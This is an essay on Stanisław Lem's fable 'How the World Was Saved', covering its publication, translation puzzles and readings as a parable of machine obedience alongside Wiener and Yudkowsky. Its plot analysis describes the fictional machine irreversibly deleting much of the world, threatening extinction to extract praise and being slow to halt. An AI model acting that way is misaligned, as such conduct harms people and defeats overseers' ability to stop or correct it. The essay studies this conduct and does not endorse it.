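# Stanisław Lem's machine that could make anything beginning with N

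## The story and its publication, 1964 to 1974

"How the World Was Saved" (in Polish "Jak ocalał świat") is a comic short story by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006). In it, an inventor named Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with n. When his rival Klapaucius orders it to do Nothing, it starts to delete the world. People who discuss artificial intelligence might cite the story because the machine seems like an early depiction of a computer that follows an order literally and produces a result nobody wanted.

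A magical or mechanical servant that grants the words of a request rather than what the speaker meant is commonly called a literal genie. TV Tropes, a website where fans catalogue storytelling devices, applies the label to this story, with the mock moral that a literal genie should have an "Undo" button. How well the label fits depends on details that short retellings tend to omit, especially what happens just after the last order.

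### Publication

Wydawnictwo Literackie, a publisher in Kraków, published the story in 1964 in *Bajki robotów* (Fables for Robots), a volume of fairy tales set among robot kings and knights. Lem was in the middle of his most productive years. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* puts his output at seventeen books in the dozen years after the "Polish October", the political thaw of 1956. The first printing was small, at 7,000 copies according to Author Wars' bibliographic record *Bajki robotów*, which takes the figure from a 1981 Lem bibliography by Franz Rottensteiner and Klaus Staemmler.

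Orders also go wrong elsewhere in the same volume. In one fable, according to Culture.pl, a machine on the moon is supposed to perform an "electrojump" (*elektroskok*), but a transmission error changes one letter and the result is an "electrodragon" (*elektrosmok*) that threatens the planet. Trurl's machine, by contrast, receives its order intact.

Three of the fables, "How the World Was Saved", "Trurl's Machine" and a story titled "A Good Shellacking" in English, introduce Trurl and Klapaucius. In 1965 they moved to *Cyberiada*, a new book mostly about the pair. Seabury Press of New York published the English version, *The Cyberiad: Fables for the Cybernetic Age*, in 1974, translated by Michael Kandel and with drawings by Daniel Mróz. Some sources give other dates for this edition. The Kirkus review, for instance, dates it to January 1973, but the book's copyright page gives 1974. "How the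 World Was Saved" also appeared in Philip Strick's 1975 anthology *Antigrav: Cosmic Comedies*.

"How the World Was Saved" comes before the sallies in *The Cyberiad*, although people sometimes cite it as the "First Sally". Davis, in *The Cyberiad by Stanisław Lem* (2019), divides the English book's fifteen stories into three that set the scene, nine that follow and three that close the collection. The middle nine are the sallies, numbered from one to seven with two extras marked "A". The first of them is "The Trap of Gargantius", which did not appear until the 1965 volume. A sally is an expedition, and in "How the World Was Saved" nobody goes further than Trurl's front yard. The mistake is still easy to make, because the story is the first in the book and does not present itself as separate from the series.

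Lem calls Trurl and Klapaucius "constructors". They design and build machines, sometimes to order and sometimes to please themselves, and they hold "Diplomas of Perpetual Omnipotence", which Davis compares to the title of a medieval magician. They are robots, although Lem never says so in this story and Klapaucius even turns pale at the end. They are friends, but neither can bear to see the other succeed. Culture.pl describes them as technically all-powerful, vain and malicious, and their vanity does as much damage in this story as their technology.

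### The first tests

Lem's official website, Lem.pl, carries Kandel's English text in full. The copy has scanning errors, but its closing sentence matches the printed edition as quoted in *The Cyberiad* (1998), Cohen's review of the book.

Trurl first tries the machine alone. It makes needles, nankeens (yellowish cotton trousers) and negligees, then follows his order to nail them all to narghiles (water pipes) filled with narcotics. It does this "to the letter", as Kandel puns. Trurl then asks for a longer and odder list of things, including noodles, neutrons, noses and nymphs. The machine makes everything he asks for except natrium.

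The machine has never heard of natrium. Trurl explains that he means sodium, the metal, and the machine replies that sodium starts with an s. When Trurl appeals to the Latin name, the machine answers that almost any object begins with n in one language or another, so a machine that accepted n-words from all of them could make everything in the alphabet, and Trurl did not build that machine. "I can't go beyond what you programmed," it says. The plot depends on this narrow limit, which the machine knows and defends against its maker. The Kirkus notice wrongly described it as a machine "that can do everything".

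Trurl gives up on sodium and orders Night. The machine makes a small but properly dark one. Satisfied, he invites Klapaucius over and praises the machine for so long that his guest gets annoyed and asks to test it himself. Trurl agrees, provided the request starts with n.

Klapaucius asks for Nature. The yard fills at once with naturalists, who publish fat books and tear up one another's. Martyrs to Nature burn on pyres in the distance, mushroom-shaped clouds go up, and a few old men sit apart and scribble on scraps of paper. In Polish, as Cohen notes, the request is for science, which makes the joke about scholars more direct. Trurl is delighted, but Klapaucius refuses to accept that a mob is Nature. He promises to admit that the machine is all Trurl claims if it manages two more tasks, which he then words to try to defeat it.

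Klapaucius next asks for Negative. Trurl protests that he has no idea what that could be, and Klapaucius says that it is the opposite of positive, as in a negative attitude or the negative of a photograph. By then the machine is already making antiprotons, antielectrons and other antiparticles, and it continues until a whole antiworld hangs glowing over the constructors' heads. Klapaucius grudgingly accepts this.

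Antiprotons do not begin with n, and neither do the pyres and subpoenas that arrived with the naturalists. The machine will not make sodium under a foreign name, but once it accepts a word beginning with n, it makes whatever it thinks the word covers, even things that begin with other letters. Lem does not point this out, and neither constructor notices it.

### The order to do Nothing

The third command is "Machine, do Nothing!" Until now the two constructors have mostly told the machine to make or produce things. Klapaucius changes the verb, and in English "do nothing" ordinarily means to stay idle. Readers can see from the capital letter that Nothing is a thing to be made, but a listener can't hear the capital.

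The machine sits still, and Klapaucius rubs his hands, sure that he has won. Trurl objects that Klapaucius asked the machine to do nothing, and it is doing nothing. Klapaucius answers that he asked for Nothing with a capital N, and that the machine has merely failed to act. When Trurl retorts that nothing is nothing, Klapaucius says that ordinary nothing is what idleness produces, while the Nothing he ordered is "dynamic, aggressive Nothingness", a supreme and universal nonexistence. Since the machine has not delivered it, he argues, Trurl has lost.

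Trurl shouts that Klapaucius is confusing the machine. The machine then asks how they can bicker at such a time. It says it knows what Nothing is, along with Nullity, Nihility and several other synonyms beginning with n, and advises them to take a last look at their world.

While it sat still, the machine may have been obeying the order in its everyday sense. On this reading, it stayed idle, as Trurl said, and changed course only when Klapaucius explained at length that he wanted something else. Trurl's alarm fits this, because he plainly thinks the explanation is doing the harm. Or the machine may have understood the order as Nothing from the start, and was already carrying it out, or preparing to, while the two argued. Its impatience with their bickering supports this second reading, and so does the episode with Negative, when it began before anyone had told it what the word meant. Cohen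 retells the scene this way, with the constructors thinking the machine is idle until it informs them that it has been creating Nothing.

Lem does not say whether the machine was idle at first or working all along, and the two readings make quite different stories about obedience. If it was idle, it later destroyed things because Klapaucius had spelled out what he meant and it believed him. If it was already working, it chose the catastrophic sense of an ambiguous phrase without asking.

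### How the world comes apart

The machine makes Nothing by removing things one at a time, as if each had never existed. The first to vanish all begin with n, including nolars, nightzebs and nallyrakers. The joke is that no reader has heard of them, because things that never existed leave no memory behind. For a while this looks like an improvement, because the machine also removes nonsense, neglect, nausea and nepotism, but then the surroundings begin to thin out.

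Trurl is worried. Klapaucius, still trying to win, says the machine is worthless because it is only removing things that begin with n, not producing universal Nothingness. The machine replies that it started with n out of habit. Creating and destroying are different matters, it says, and because it can do everything that begins with n, including Nothingness, it can wipe out the rest as well. It reasoned the same way about the antiprotons, on a smaller scale. It can therefore destroy sodium, although it could not make any.

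The machine then tells them that they have less than a minute left to exist, and that Klapaucius must use the time to say that it is everything it was programmed to be. Without being ordered to, it is holding the world hostage for the verdict Klapaucius promised when he set his terms.

Klapaucius begins to object, then sees that things beginning with other letters are disappearing too: the gruncheons, the targalisks, the worches and the pritons. He screams at the machine to stop and takes back everything he has said. The last of the plusters, laries and zits disappear before it comes to a halt. It is unclear whether the machine responded to his order or to his surrender.

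The sky has suffered worst, with only a few separate points of light where worches and zits once shone. When Klapaucius protests, the machine says that it carried out his order, or rather only started to. It explains that it wanted to be "vindicated", but if it had made Nothing at a single stroke, Trurl, the sky, Klapaucius and the machine itself would all have ceased to exist, leaving nobody to say or hear that the order had been carried out.

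This is hard to reconcile with the machine's threat, a moment earlier, to end everything within a minute. If it needed a living Klapaucius to certify its success, the threat was either a bluff or a plan that would have defeated its own purpose. Lem leaves the contradiction unresolved. In either case, the machine slowed the job down for a reason of its own rather than simply executing the instruction, and the delay gave Klapaucius time to call it off.

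He asks for one thing more, the return of the zits, without which life has lost its charm. The machine cannot oblige, because zits are in z. It could destroy under every letter, but it can create only under n, and what it offers to bring back is nonsense, narrowmindedness, neuralgia and the like. So the "Undo" button that TV Tropes recommends does exist, and it works for one letter, mainly on things that nobody misses. (By the same rule the machine ought to be able to restore the nolars and the nightzebs. It does not mention them, and Klapaucius does not ask.)

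The machine blames Klapaucius, whom it calls "envious one", and doubts that later generations will thank him. He hopes feebly that they may not notice, and slinks home without meeting Trurl's eye. The narrator adds that the world has been full of holes ever since, and that the zits will not return because every attempt to build a similar machine for another letter has failed.

The ending turns the story into a mock legend about why the night sky is mostly black. The darkness between the stars is the part of Klapaucius's order that the machine had time to complete. Lem knew that this was bad physics. In a comment on another *Cyberiad* story, reproduced on Lem.pl, he says that modern physics has no true "nothing", since even a vacuum is full of virtual particles. The title, "How the World Was Saved", is a grim joke, because the only rescue is that the machine, which wanted praise, worked slowly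 enough for a frightened Klapaucius to interrupt it. The world that survives is the one readers know, with a few stars and no zits.

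## The Polish wordplay and how translators handled it

In Polish, the order that nearly ends the world is "Masz zrobić Nic!" *Nic* means "nothing", and both words happen to start with n. The verb *zrobić* means both "make" and "do", so Klapaucius asks for Nothing with the same verb that Trurl used to ask for thread, whereas in English he uses a different verb.

Polish also uses double negation, which standard English lacks. A sentence with *nic* ("nothing") needs *nie* ("not") on the verb as well, so "I do nothing" becomes *nic nie robię*, "I don't do nothing", and the two negatives do not cancel. To keep the machine idle, Klapaucius would have to say *nie rób nic* ("don't do anything"). He leaves out the *nie*, so *nic* becomes an object for the machine to make, like thread or a nose.

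The Polish linguist Jolanta Tambor (2006), in *Stanisław Lem*, traces the quarrel to the word *nie*. Trurl protests that Klapaucius told the machine *nic nie robić*, but Trurl has added the *nie* himself and is defending the machine against an order that nobody gave. In Kandel's English, he says "You asked it to do nothing", which repeats the order exactly, apart from the capital letter. Trurl then insists that *zrobić Nic* and *nie zrobić nic* mean the same thing. In Polish, he is losing the argument and his claim is bad grammar, but Kandel shortens it to "Nothing is nothing!", which sounds quite reasonable.

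The order is therefore much less ambiguous in Polish, where a listener can hear that the *nie* is missing. The English relies on a capital N, which is inaudible. Tambor thinks English readers can work out both senses from "to do Nothing", but she doubts that the English is as precise.

The meaning of the request is open to some doubt even in Polish. People do not normally ask a machine to make nothing, so a sympathetic listener might take the odd phrase for a slip, as Trurl seems to. The machine also stays motionless for quite a while (*przez dłuższy czas*), longer than Kandel's "The machine sat still" suggests, perhaps because it is puzzled. But it has less reason than the machine in the English version to think that Klapaucius wants it idle.

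Kandel had no good way around this. "Make Nothing!" would have been closer to the Polish, but Trurl could hardly have mistaken it for an order to sit still, so the quarrel would have made no sense. "Do Nothing!" keeps the quarrel plausible, but it also makes Trurl's mistake seem reasonable.

### A grammar lesson

Tambor, who directs the School of Polish Language and Culture at the University of Silesia, also teaches with the story. *Stanisław Lem a Fantasist Who Gave Names to His Dreams* (Sztuka, 2021) describes her method. When foreign students, especially English speakers, ask why Poles repeat their negatives, she gives them the scene in which two angry constructors argue about this. She reports that the students stop disputing the rule after the exercise.

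Her edition for learners, Lem's *Jak ocalał świat* (2013), rates the story B1–B2, or intermediate, the easiest of the book's three Trurl stories. Nearly fifty pages of exercises follow the stories. The book reached a fourth edition in 2019.

Sztuka's article accidentally illustrates the difficulty. In the Polish original, *Stanisław Lem fantasta, który nazywał swoje marzenia*, the constructors are so busy arguing about negatives that they almost fail to stop the machine. The English version drops a negative and reads "they almost stop the machine", which implies that they fail and the world is destroyed.

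### Sky, science and the wrong side of the cloth

The other orders change more in translation than the famous one. Reportedly, Trurl's last test in the Polish is *niebo*, and Klapaucius's first two requests are *nauka* and *nice*. Cohen's review also gives science (*nauka*) as Klapaucius's first request.

| Moment in the story | Polish | Literal meaning | Kandel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trurl's first test | *nici* | thread | needles |
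| Trurl's last test | *niebo* | sky | Night |
| Klapaucius's first order | *nauka* | science, scholarship | Nature |
| His second | *nice* | the reverse side of a cloth | Negative |
| His third | *Masz zrobić Nic!* | You are to make Nothing! | do Nothing! |
| His plea | *Nie rób Niebytu!!* | Don't make Nonbeing!! | Don't do Nothing!! |

The change from science to Nature matters most. English has no everyday word for science that begins with n, so Kandel turned Lem's scholars into naturalists and kept the rest of the scene, much of which no longer fits. The martyrs and mushroom clouds make sense for science, but naturalists are not usually to blame for the bomb. The old men scribbling on scraps of paper also look more like theoretical physicists than naturalists.

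The change also affects how well the machine seems to follow orders. In the Polish, Klapaucius asks for science and gets a mob of quarrelling scientists. This is what he asked for, in an unflattering form, and his objection is snobbish. In English his objection is correct, because a mob of naturalists is not Nature. Anyone who knows only Kandel's version will conclude that the machine had already botched an order before Klapaucius asked for Nothing, but the Polish gives much less reason to think so.

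Kandel replaces the sky with Night, which is a smaller loss and perhaps a gain. In the Polish, Trurl has the machine make a little sky, and at the end the real sky is damaged most, while Klapaucius cries "Wielkie nieba!" ("Great heavens!"). Kandel's "Great Gauss!" drops the echo, but his Night foreshadows the darkness between the stars.

*Nice*, pronounced roughly "neetseh", differs by one letter from *nic*, "nothing", so in Polish the second request already hints at the third. The first thing the machine makes, *nici* (thread), is an even earlier hint, because Poles say *nici z tego* when a plan has come to nothing. Kandel's "needles" keeps the connection to sewing but loses this hint. His "Negative" works well for *nice* because it preserves the idea of turning a thing inside out and suits a machine that responds with antimatter.

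### Subtracting a negative

English readers can easily miss a joke in the abstractions that the machine deletes. A blog post, *Poetic prose analysis and outpainting* (2022), reproduces part of the Polish text, which closely matches the printed edition in the lines that Tambor quotes. In this passage, the machine removes *niesmak* (distaste), *niepospolitość* (uncommonness), *niewiara* (unbelief), *niedosyt* (not having had enough), *nienasycenie* (insatiability) and *niemoc* (powerlessness).

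All six begin with the prefix *nie-*, the same "not" that Klapaucius left out of his order. Without it, *niemoc* becomes *moc* (power), *niewiara* becomes *wiara* (faith), and *niesmak* becomes *smak* (taste). Deleting powerlessness leaves power, just as subtracting a negative number adds, which is why the narrator remarks that the machine seems to be adding to the world when it should be subtracting. Two negatives cancel here but not in *nie rób nic*, and Lem makes a joke from each rule. The result is not always an improvement, since removing *niepospolitość* leaves only *pospolitość* (commonness).

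English forms most of its negatives with un-, in- and dis-, none of which starts with n, so Kandel was left with non-. He found four words: nonconformists, nonentities, nonsense and nonsupport. Nonsense works just like Lem's examples, since removing it leaves sense, and nonconformists may be his equivalent of *niepospolitość*. His other seven words, such as nausea, neglect and nepotism, are mostly things the world could do without. The narrator's remark still holds, but now because the machine is removing vices and ailments rather than prefixes.

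Kandel makes up for some of this by adding more names. In the Polish text, the machine uses four names for what it is about to make (*Niebyt*, *Nicość*, *Nic* and *Nieistnienie*), and in the English text on Lem.pl it uses eight.

### Gentle pćmy and gentle zits

Lem invented the things that vanish, and does not say what they are. Tambor takes them for heavenly bodies, while the Russian scholar Smerdova (2014), in *Summa Lemologiae*, leaves open whether they are objects or beings. She counts 56 words of this kind in the *Cyberiad*, all with Polish endings and none with a definition, so readers have to guess from the sound and the grammar. Lem's adjectives do not help. Klapaucius misses his "gentle" *pćmy* and his "favourite" *murkwie*, but Smerdova points out that a gentle *pćma* is hard to picture without knowing what the noun means.

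Some of the names do suggest meanings. Smerdova hears *nędza*, poverty, in *nędzioły*, and *gryźć*, to bite, in *gryzmaki*. Sztuka, reporting Tambor's view, connects *gryzmaki* with scribbling instead, and compares the ending with that of *lizak*, a lollipop. Tambor explains that Polish does not allow the consonant cluster that opens *pćmy*, just as it does not allow the r and l that end Trurl's name. Without the p, the word is *ćmy*, the ordinary Polish word for moths. The blog post includes a language model's attempts to retell the Polish in English. The model's guesses for *kambuzele* were cabins in one version, kettles in another and a type of food in a third.

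Kandel did not try to translate the names, but he kept the same number of them as Lem, who removes seven things beginning with n, then seven others, then four more before the machine stops. In Polish, the narrator misses the *gwajdolnice* and Klapaucius misses his *murkwie*, but neither name appears in any of the lists. Kandel's version is tidier, because both of them miss only things that the reader has already seen disappear.

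"Worches" means as little in English as *gryzmaki* does in Polish, or less, since it doesn't suggest biting or scribbling. "Zits" has the opposite problem because it is already American slang for pimples. In Polish, Klapaucius's lament for the gentle *pćmy* is silly and also a little sad. In Kandel's version he bellows "I want my zits!", which is a very good joke but loses most of the sadness.

### What the machine wants to hear

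Near the end, the Polish machine wants Klapaucius to say that it is truly universal and that it carries out orders properly (*wykonuję rozkazy jak się należy*). Kandel's machine instead demands to hear, before it finishes, that it is "everything I was programmed to be". The translation therefore changes what the machine wants credit for, from being an obedient servant to being a successful design, which is a compliment to Trurl.

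The same thing happens after the machine stops. In Polish it tells Klapaucius that it has begun to do only what he ordered. Kandel moves the "only", so that the machine "only began to execute" the order, which describes how far it got instead of defending its obedience. Klapaucius answers in Polish that he ordered it to make *Nicość*, Nothingness, which is practically a confession. In English he splutters "I tell you to do Nothing", and can still just about pretend he meant something harmless.

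Klapaucius's plea to stop, "Nie rób Niebytu!!", uses the philosophical word for nonbeing and has only one possible meaning. Kandel's translation, "Don't do Nothing!!", can be read as careful English, where the capital makes it cancel the order, or as dialect, where it tells the machine not to do anything. Either would save the world, so the ambiguity is harmless here. Kandel's wording also matches, word for word, the ordinary Polish way to say "do nothing", which uses a double negative. Whether or not he intended it, Kandel introduced double negation where Lem had not used it.

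### Hofstadter and the footnote

Kandel took greater liberties elsewhere in the book, in a related story where a machine has to write a poem in which every word begins with the same letter. *Seduced, shaggy Samson snored* (Wichary, 2015) compares the two versions. Lem's poem uses C and is about "cyberotics", while Kandel's uses S and is about a haircut. The Russian version in *In eternal rhyme* (2018), a blog post that collects translations of the poems, uses K. Translators can change the letter in that story because the plot does not depend on it, but changing the N machine's letter would require a different word for Nothing.

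The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the N machine as a test case in chapter 3 of *Le Ton beau de Marot* (1997), his book on translation. According to a reader's blog, *Struggling with Hofstadter* (2010), the difficulty is one crucial word whose English equivalent has the wrong spelling for the plot. The blog does not name the word, but the most likely candidate is *nauka*. It can hardly be *nic*, since "nothing" also starts with n.

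Hofstadter first offers his own version of a few paragraphs, made while he was learning Polish. The blogger complains that it alters parts of the plot and hides a considerable linguistic flaw. Hofstadter then prints versions by two other people, each of whom changes a different element of the story. He lists these solutions and adds three more, two of which he calls "barely plausible, fairly desperate manoeuvres". Five further options follow, the first of which is to translate the word literally and explain in a footnote that the Polish word has the right spelling.

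Hofstadter calls this use of a footnote a "total wimp-out". The blogger was appalled, and argued that a footnote keeps what the author wrote and that readers can still follow the story once they are told about the spelling. The blogger conceded that it might not be the best solution but considered it legitimate. Later in the book, Hofstadter attacks Vladimir Nabokov's literal translation of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in similar terms, though he admits finding it useful for checking what the Russian meant.

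That admission somewhat strengthens the case for a footnote. Many people now cite this story as evidence about how machines obey, and they need to know that Klapaucius asked for science and that his last order left out the usual *nie*. They can't learn either fact from English wordplay, however witty it is. Hofstadter is still right that a joke with a footnote is no longer much of a joke, and *The Cyberiad* would be a worse book if Kandel had annotated every n.

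### Other languages

Wichary names translators of *The Cyberiad* into German, Greek, Hungarian, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The usual words for "nothing" in Hungarian (*semmi*), Greek (*típota*) and Swedish (*ingenting*) don't begin with N, so a translator must either choose another letter or find a rarer word, such as the Hungarian *nemlét*, "nonbeing". German has *nichts*, which is capitalized when used as a noun. But German lacks double negation, so a spoken order to make *Nichts* can sound like an order to be idle, much as it does in English.

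Sodium is also hard to translate, because the machine's first refusal makes sense only if the metal's everyday name does not start with n. The name is *Natrium* in German and *natrium* in Swedish, and it is similar in Russian, Greek and Hungarian. In these languages the machine should be able to make sodium, so the translator has to rework the scene.

Spanish may suit the wordplay best of the six languages. *Nada* starts with n, *hacer* means both "do" and "make", idleness requires a double negative (*no hacer nada*), and sodium is *sodio*. But the Spanish for science is *ciencia*, which doesn't start with n, so a translator still has to find a solution for *nauka*.

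The title varies too, and only the English "Was Saved" suggests that somebody rescued the world. The Polish *ocalał* means that the world survived. The German title, which BookBrainz's *Jak ocalał świat* gives as "Wie die Welt noch einmal davonkam", means roughly that the world got away with it once more, and Smerdova's Russian title also has the world surviving.

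## Reading the story as a warning about literal obedience

Stories about servants who grant the wrong thing are much older than computers, and readers who take "How the World Was Saved" as a warning about literal obedience place Trurl's machine among those servants. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a dried paw for £200, and the money arrives as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

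### From the monkey's paw to the Outcome Pump

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied both tales to automation four years before Lem's story appeared. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine may work too fast for its owner to know when to turn it off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points at the cost of losing the country. If people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

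Wiener returned to the subject in 1964, the year of Lem's story. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he writes that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father in "The Monkey's Paw" never said that he didn't want the money if it meant his son's death. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine that plays a war game for victory will pursue it even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

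*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) reports that Lem followed the literature on cybernetics closely, so he may have known the 1960 article. But there is no evidence that it inspired Trurl's machine.

The best-known modern version is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. It imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller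 than an entire human morality", because any value left out may matter.

Some readers took this to mean that an AI could never understand what people value. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to clarify that his point was how much a machine's goals would have to contain, and that a machine could know all of it without wanting any of it. Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) was about that distinction. Bensinger pointed out that an AI could understand the instruction "be friendly" perfectly and still have other aims. He was answering the argument that an AI that can't understand the instruction is too stupid to be dangerous, while one that understands it only needs to be told. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* repeats Bensinger's phrase, but also argues that training on human writing probably teaches current systems early on what people mean by honesty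 and helpfulness.

Writers on AI safety who cite Lem's N machine by name are hard to find. In 2013 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, pointed out how much Wiener's article had in common with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, but Lem has had less of this attention. Even Brown, whose subject is Lem and machine intelligence, discusses the essay *Summa Technologiae* and the superintelligent computer Golem XIV, and mentions the poetry machine from *The Cyberiad*, but not the N machine. The literal-genie reading comes mostly from reviewers and fans.

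### The case for the literal genie

Cohen states this reading most plainly, writing that the machine is "not to blame" because "it did only what was asked of it". In the Kirkus review's one-sentence plot summary, somebody asks the machine to do nothing, and this almost destroys the universe.

The text gives this reading some support. The machine refuses to make sodium because of its spelling, and after the disaster it defends itself by pointing to the order. Like the father in "The Monkey's Paw", Klapaucius leaves out a condition he would have thought too obvious to mention. When he orders Nothing, he never says to spare the sky or himself. He also asks for something other than what he really wants, which is to win an argument with Trurl. Wiener could have used the scene as an example of giving a machine a colourful imitation of one's real purpose.

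### The case against

But Klapaucius explains his order at length and rules out the harmless sense of "do Nothing", whereas nobody tells the monkey's paw what the £200 is for. The machine hears each constructor defend one sense of the phrase and produces the Nothing that Klapaucius described. It may have started before he finished explaining, but he had already confirmed the order by then.

A literal genie exploits the difference between what people say and what they mean. Klapaucius means what he says when he orders Nothing, but he doesn't want it. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" wants £200 and the sorcerer's apprentice wants water, while Klapaucius orders Nothing as a dare, because he thinks no machine can make it. The usual advice about genies is to word the wish more carefully, but here that would only have helped the machine destroy the world more thoroughly.

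The machine is also not consistently literal. When Klapaucius asks for Negative, it interprets the word generously and makes an antiworld, though a photographic negative would have met the request literally.

Bensinger's title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", describes the machine better than "literal genie" does, up to a point. The machine knows it is about to do something terrible, because it tells the constructors to take a last look at their world. When Klapaucius later acts surprised, the machine understands him, but it tells him not to "pretend to be a greater idiot than you are" and carries on. Unlike Bensinger's genie, though, it does care about praise from Klapaucius.

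A defender of the literal reading could reply that the machine is still taking Klapaucius too literally. People say all sorts of things in a quarrel, and a sensible listener would have doubted that he seriously wanted the universe to end. This is a fair criticism, since the machine never asks him whether he is sure. But a cleverer machine would have been safer only if this one failed to notice that he was bluffing, not if it noticed and didn't mind. Its remark about idiots suggests that it thought he knew what he was asking for, and its farewell to the constructors shows that it expected them to lose everything. Neither proves that it saw through the bluff, but they make it unlikely that it simply misunderstood him.

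Lem did write about a machine that grants wishes in "A Good Shellacking", another of the three fables from 1964. Rothfork (1977) explains in *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction* that this Machine to Grant Your Every Wish is a fake. Trurl is hiding inside to spy on Klapaucius.

### Envy, pride and the alphabet

The machine blames the disaster on Klapaucius's envy. It isn't neutral, but the narrator supports its account of the motive, since Klapaucius asks to test the machine only after Trurl's boasting has annoyed him. Rothfork thinks envy is only the apparent cause and the real one is Klapaucius's "semantical and philosophical interest". In this reading, the three orders trace a history of fiction, from copying nature to making a separate world out of words. The underlying problem is consciousness, which can't value one thing without devaluing another. The interpretation is ingenious, but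 it makes Klapaucius a more serious philosopher than he is, since he announces that he has won before he has even defined Nothing.

Trurl does less than he should and gets off too lightly. He has tested the machine only with his own requests, but he lets his jealous rival Klapaucius give it any order that starts with n. After the first result disappoints, he tells Klapaucius to ask for "whatever you like". When things begin to vanish, he says he hopes "nothing bad" comes of it, repeating the word Klapaucius used in his order, but he never tells the machine to stop.

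Miś (2026), in *Imagining the Future with More-than-Human Perspective in Stanisław Lem's Bajki robotów*, attributes the disaster to one constructor's envy, the other's pride, the machine's way of reasoning and the arbitrariness of the alphabet. He concludes that "no single agent can be blamed". He takes his approach from the American theorist Donna Haraway, who treats agency as shared by people, machines and other things. This approach suits a story in which every character is a robot and the harm results from a conversation. Miś also says that clearer commands would not save the future, and the story supports him, since Klapaucius's command was very clear and still led to disaster.

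Some details fit less well. Miś calls the machine's refusal to make sodium an ethical boundary, but the machine says it can't make sodium, not that it shouldn't. He also takes Klapaucius's remark that only n-things are disappearing as an attempt to contain the damage. But in Lem.pl's text the remark ends with a sneer that "nothing is what your machine, dear Trurl, is worth", so Klapaucius is still trying to win. It is also hard to blame the alphabet, since Trurl chose to build the machine around a letter.

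Several causes can also contribute to a disaster without sharing the blame equally. Klapaucius deserves most of it, because he ordered something he didn't want and kept defending the order while the world was disappearing around him. The machine comes next, because it knew what was coming before either constructor did and, as Miś himself observes, could have acted otherwise. Trurl deserves the least, because although he was careless, he did object.

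### What the letter n controls

Trurl gives no reason for choosing n, and he may never have thought of it as a safety measure. It is nevertheless the only limit on his machine, and it restricts the wording of orders when it should restrict their effects. The machine cannot make sodium, a fairly ordinary metal, but it can carry out an order for Nothing, which affects every object in the universe.

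The machine's restriction to N even makes matters worse, because Klapaucius trusts it. He panics only when he sees things beginning with other letters disappear, and by then he has wasted much of the time he had.

Klapaucius never tries to get the zits back by asking for "new zits", although the phrase begins with n, as does the Polish equivalent, *nowe pćmy*. The machine would probably refuse for the same reason it refused natrium, which is that accepting the request would let in the whole alphabet. Anyone could then order new sodium, for example. If the machine went by the name of the thing itself, it would ignore the adjective and reject "zits" because it begins with z.

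Yet this is the same machine that made antiprotons because they came under Negative. Klapaucius might have done better with a single noun that covered the zits without naming them. They used to adorn the sky, so he could have asked for Nightlights. Whether that worked would depend on what the machine thought the word included, and it has been strict about sodium and very relaxed about antimatter. In practice, then, the limit is whatever the machine decides that a word means. (If the trick did work, he would get replacements rather than the zits he had lost, though he might not have complained.)

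An instruction meant to limit the machine's effects would have to mention those effects. For example, Trurl could have told the machine to remove only what it could put back. It could then have deleted nausea and nepotism, which it knew how to restore, but would have had to stop before it reached the worches, which it could not.

### Stopping too late

Wiener thought that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and changing course. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-regulating car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. Klapaucius has similar control, since he can stop the machine by shouting. He is better off than the apprentice, who has forgotten the spell, and the owner of the Outcome Pump. The pump's makers gave it a "Regret Button" to prevent outcomes the user would hate, but a burning beam kills the owner before he can reach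 it.

Even so, the machine is slow to obey when Klapaucius screams at it to stop. In Kandel's English translation, four more kinds of thing disappear before it stops, including the zits, which he misses most.

After it is told to stop, the machine can restore only the things that begin with n. A stop command is enough when the results can be reversed, as when a factory makes too many bottles, but objections to a process that deletes things permanently need to come before it starts. Engineers also build devices that fail harmlessly, like a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener points out that this protects only against dangers someone has already recognised, and neither constructor had considered that the machine might succeed.

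### The machine's need for a witness

The machine says it worked gradually because creating Nothing instantly would have left nobody to confirm that it had obeyed. Miś describes the machine as concerned with validation rather than survival. Its vanity therefore acts as a safeguard that saves the world.

It would be unwise to rely on the machine's desire for a witness again. That desire gives it a reason to keep one person alive, but not to keep the sky, the zits or anyone else, and it needs the witness only until he has testified. The machine tells Klapaucius to praise it quickly, before it is too late, but if he had simply complied, he would have removed its reason for sparing him. The machine seems willing to accept praise extracted by threatening to end the world, though such praise is weak evidence that it deserves any.

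It didn't even need Klapaucius. It had already filled a yard with naturalists, and it could just as easily have made a notary.

### Using a fable to think about machines

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) objects to treating fiction as a guide to what AI will do. She argues that the fear of machines taking over came from novels, and that people in the AI industry have long cited stories instead of evidence. Her main example is Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), in which a nation destroys 271 years' worth of inventions. Butler said he meant the book's argument about evolving machines to illustrate a misleading analogy, but Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. Wiener's 1960 article makes the same mistake by crediting Butler with "early predictions" of this kind.

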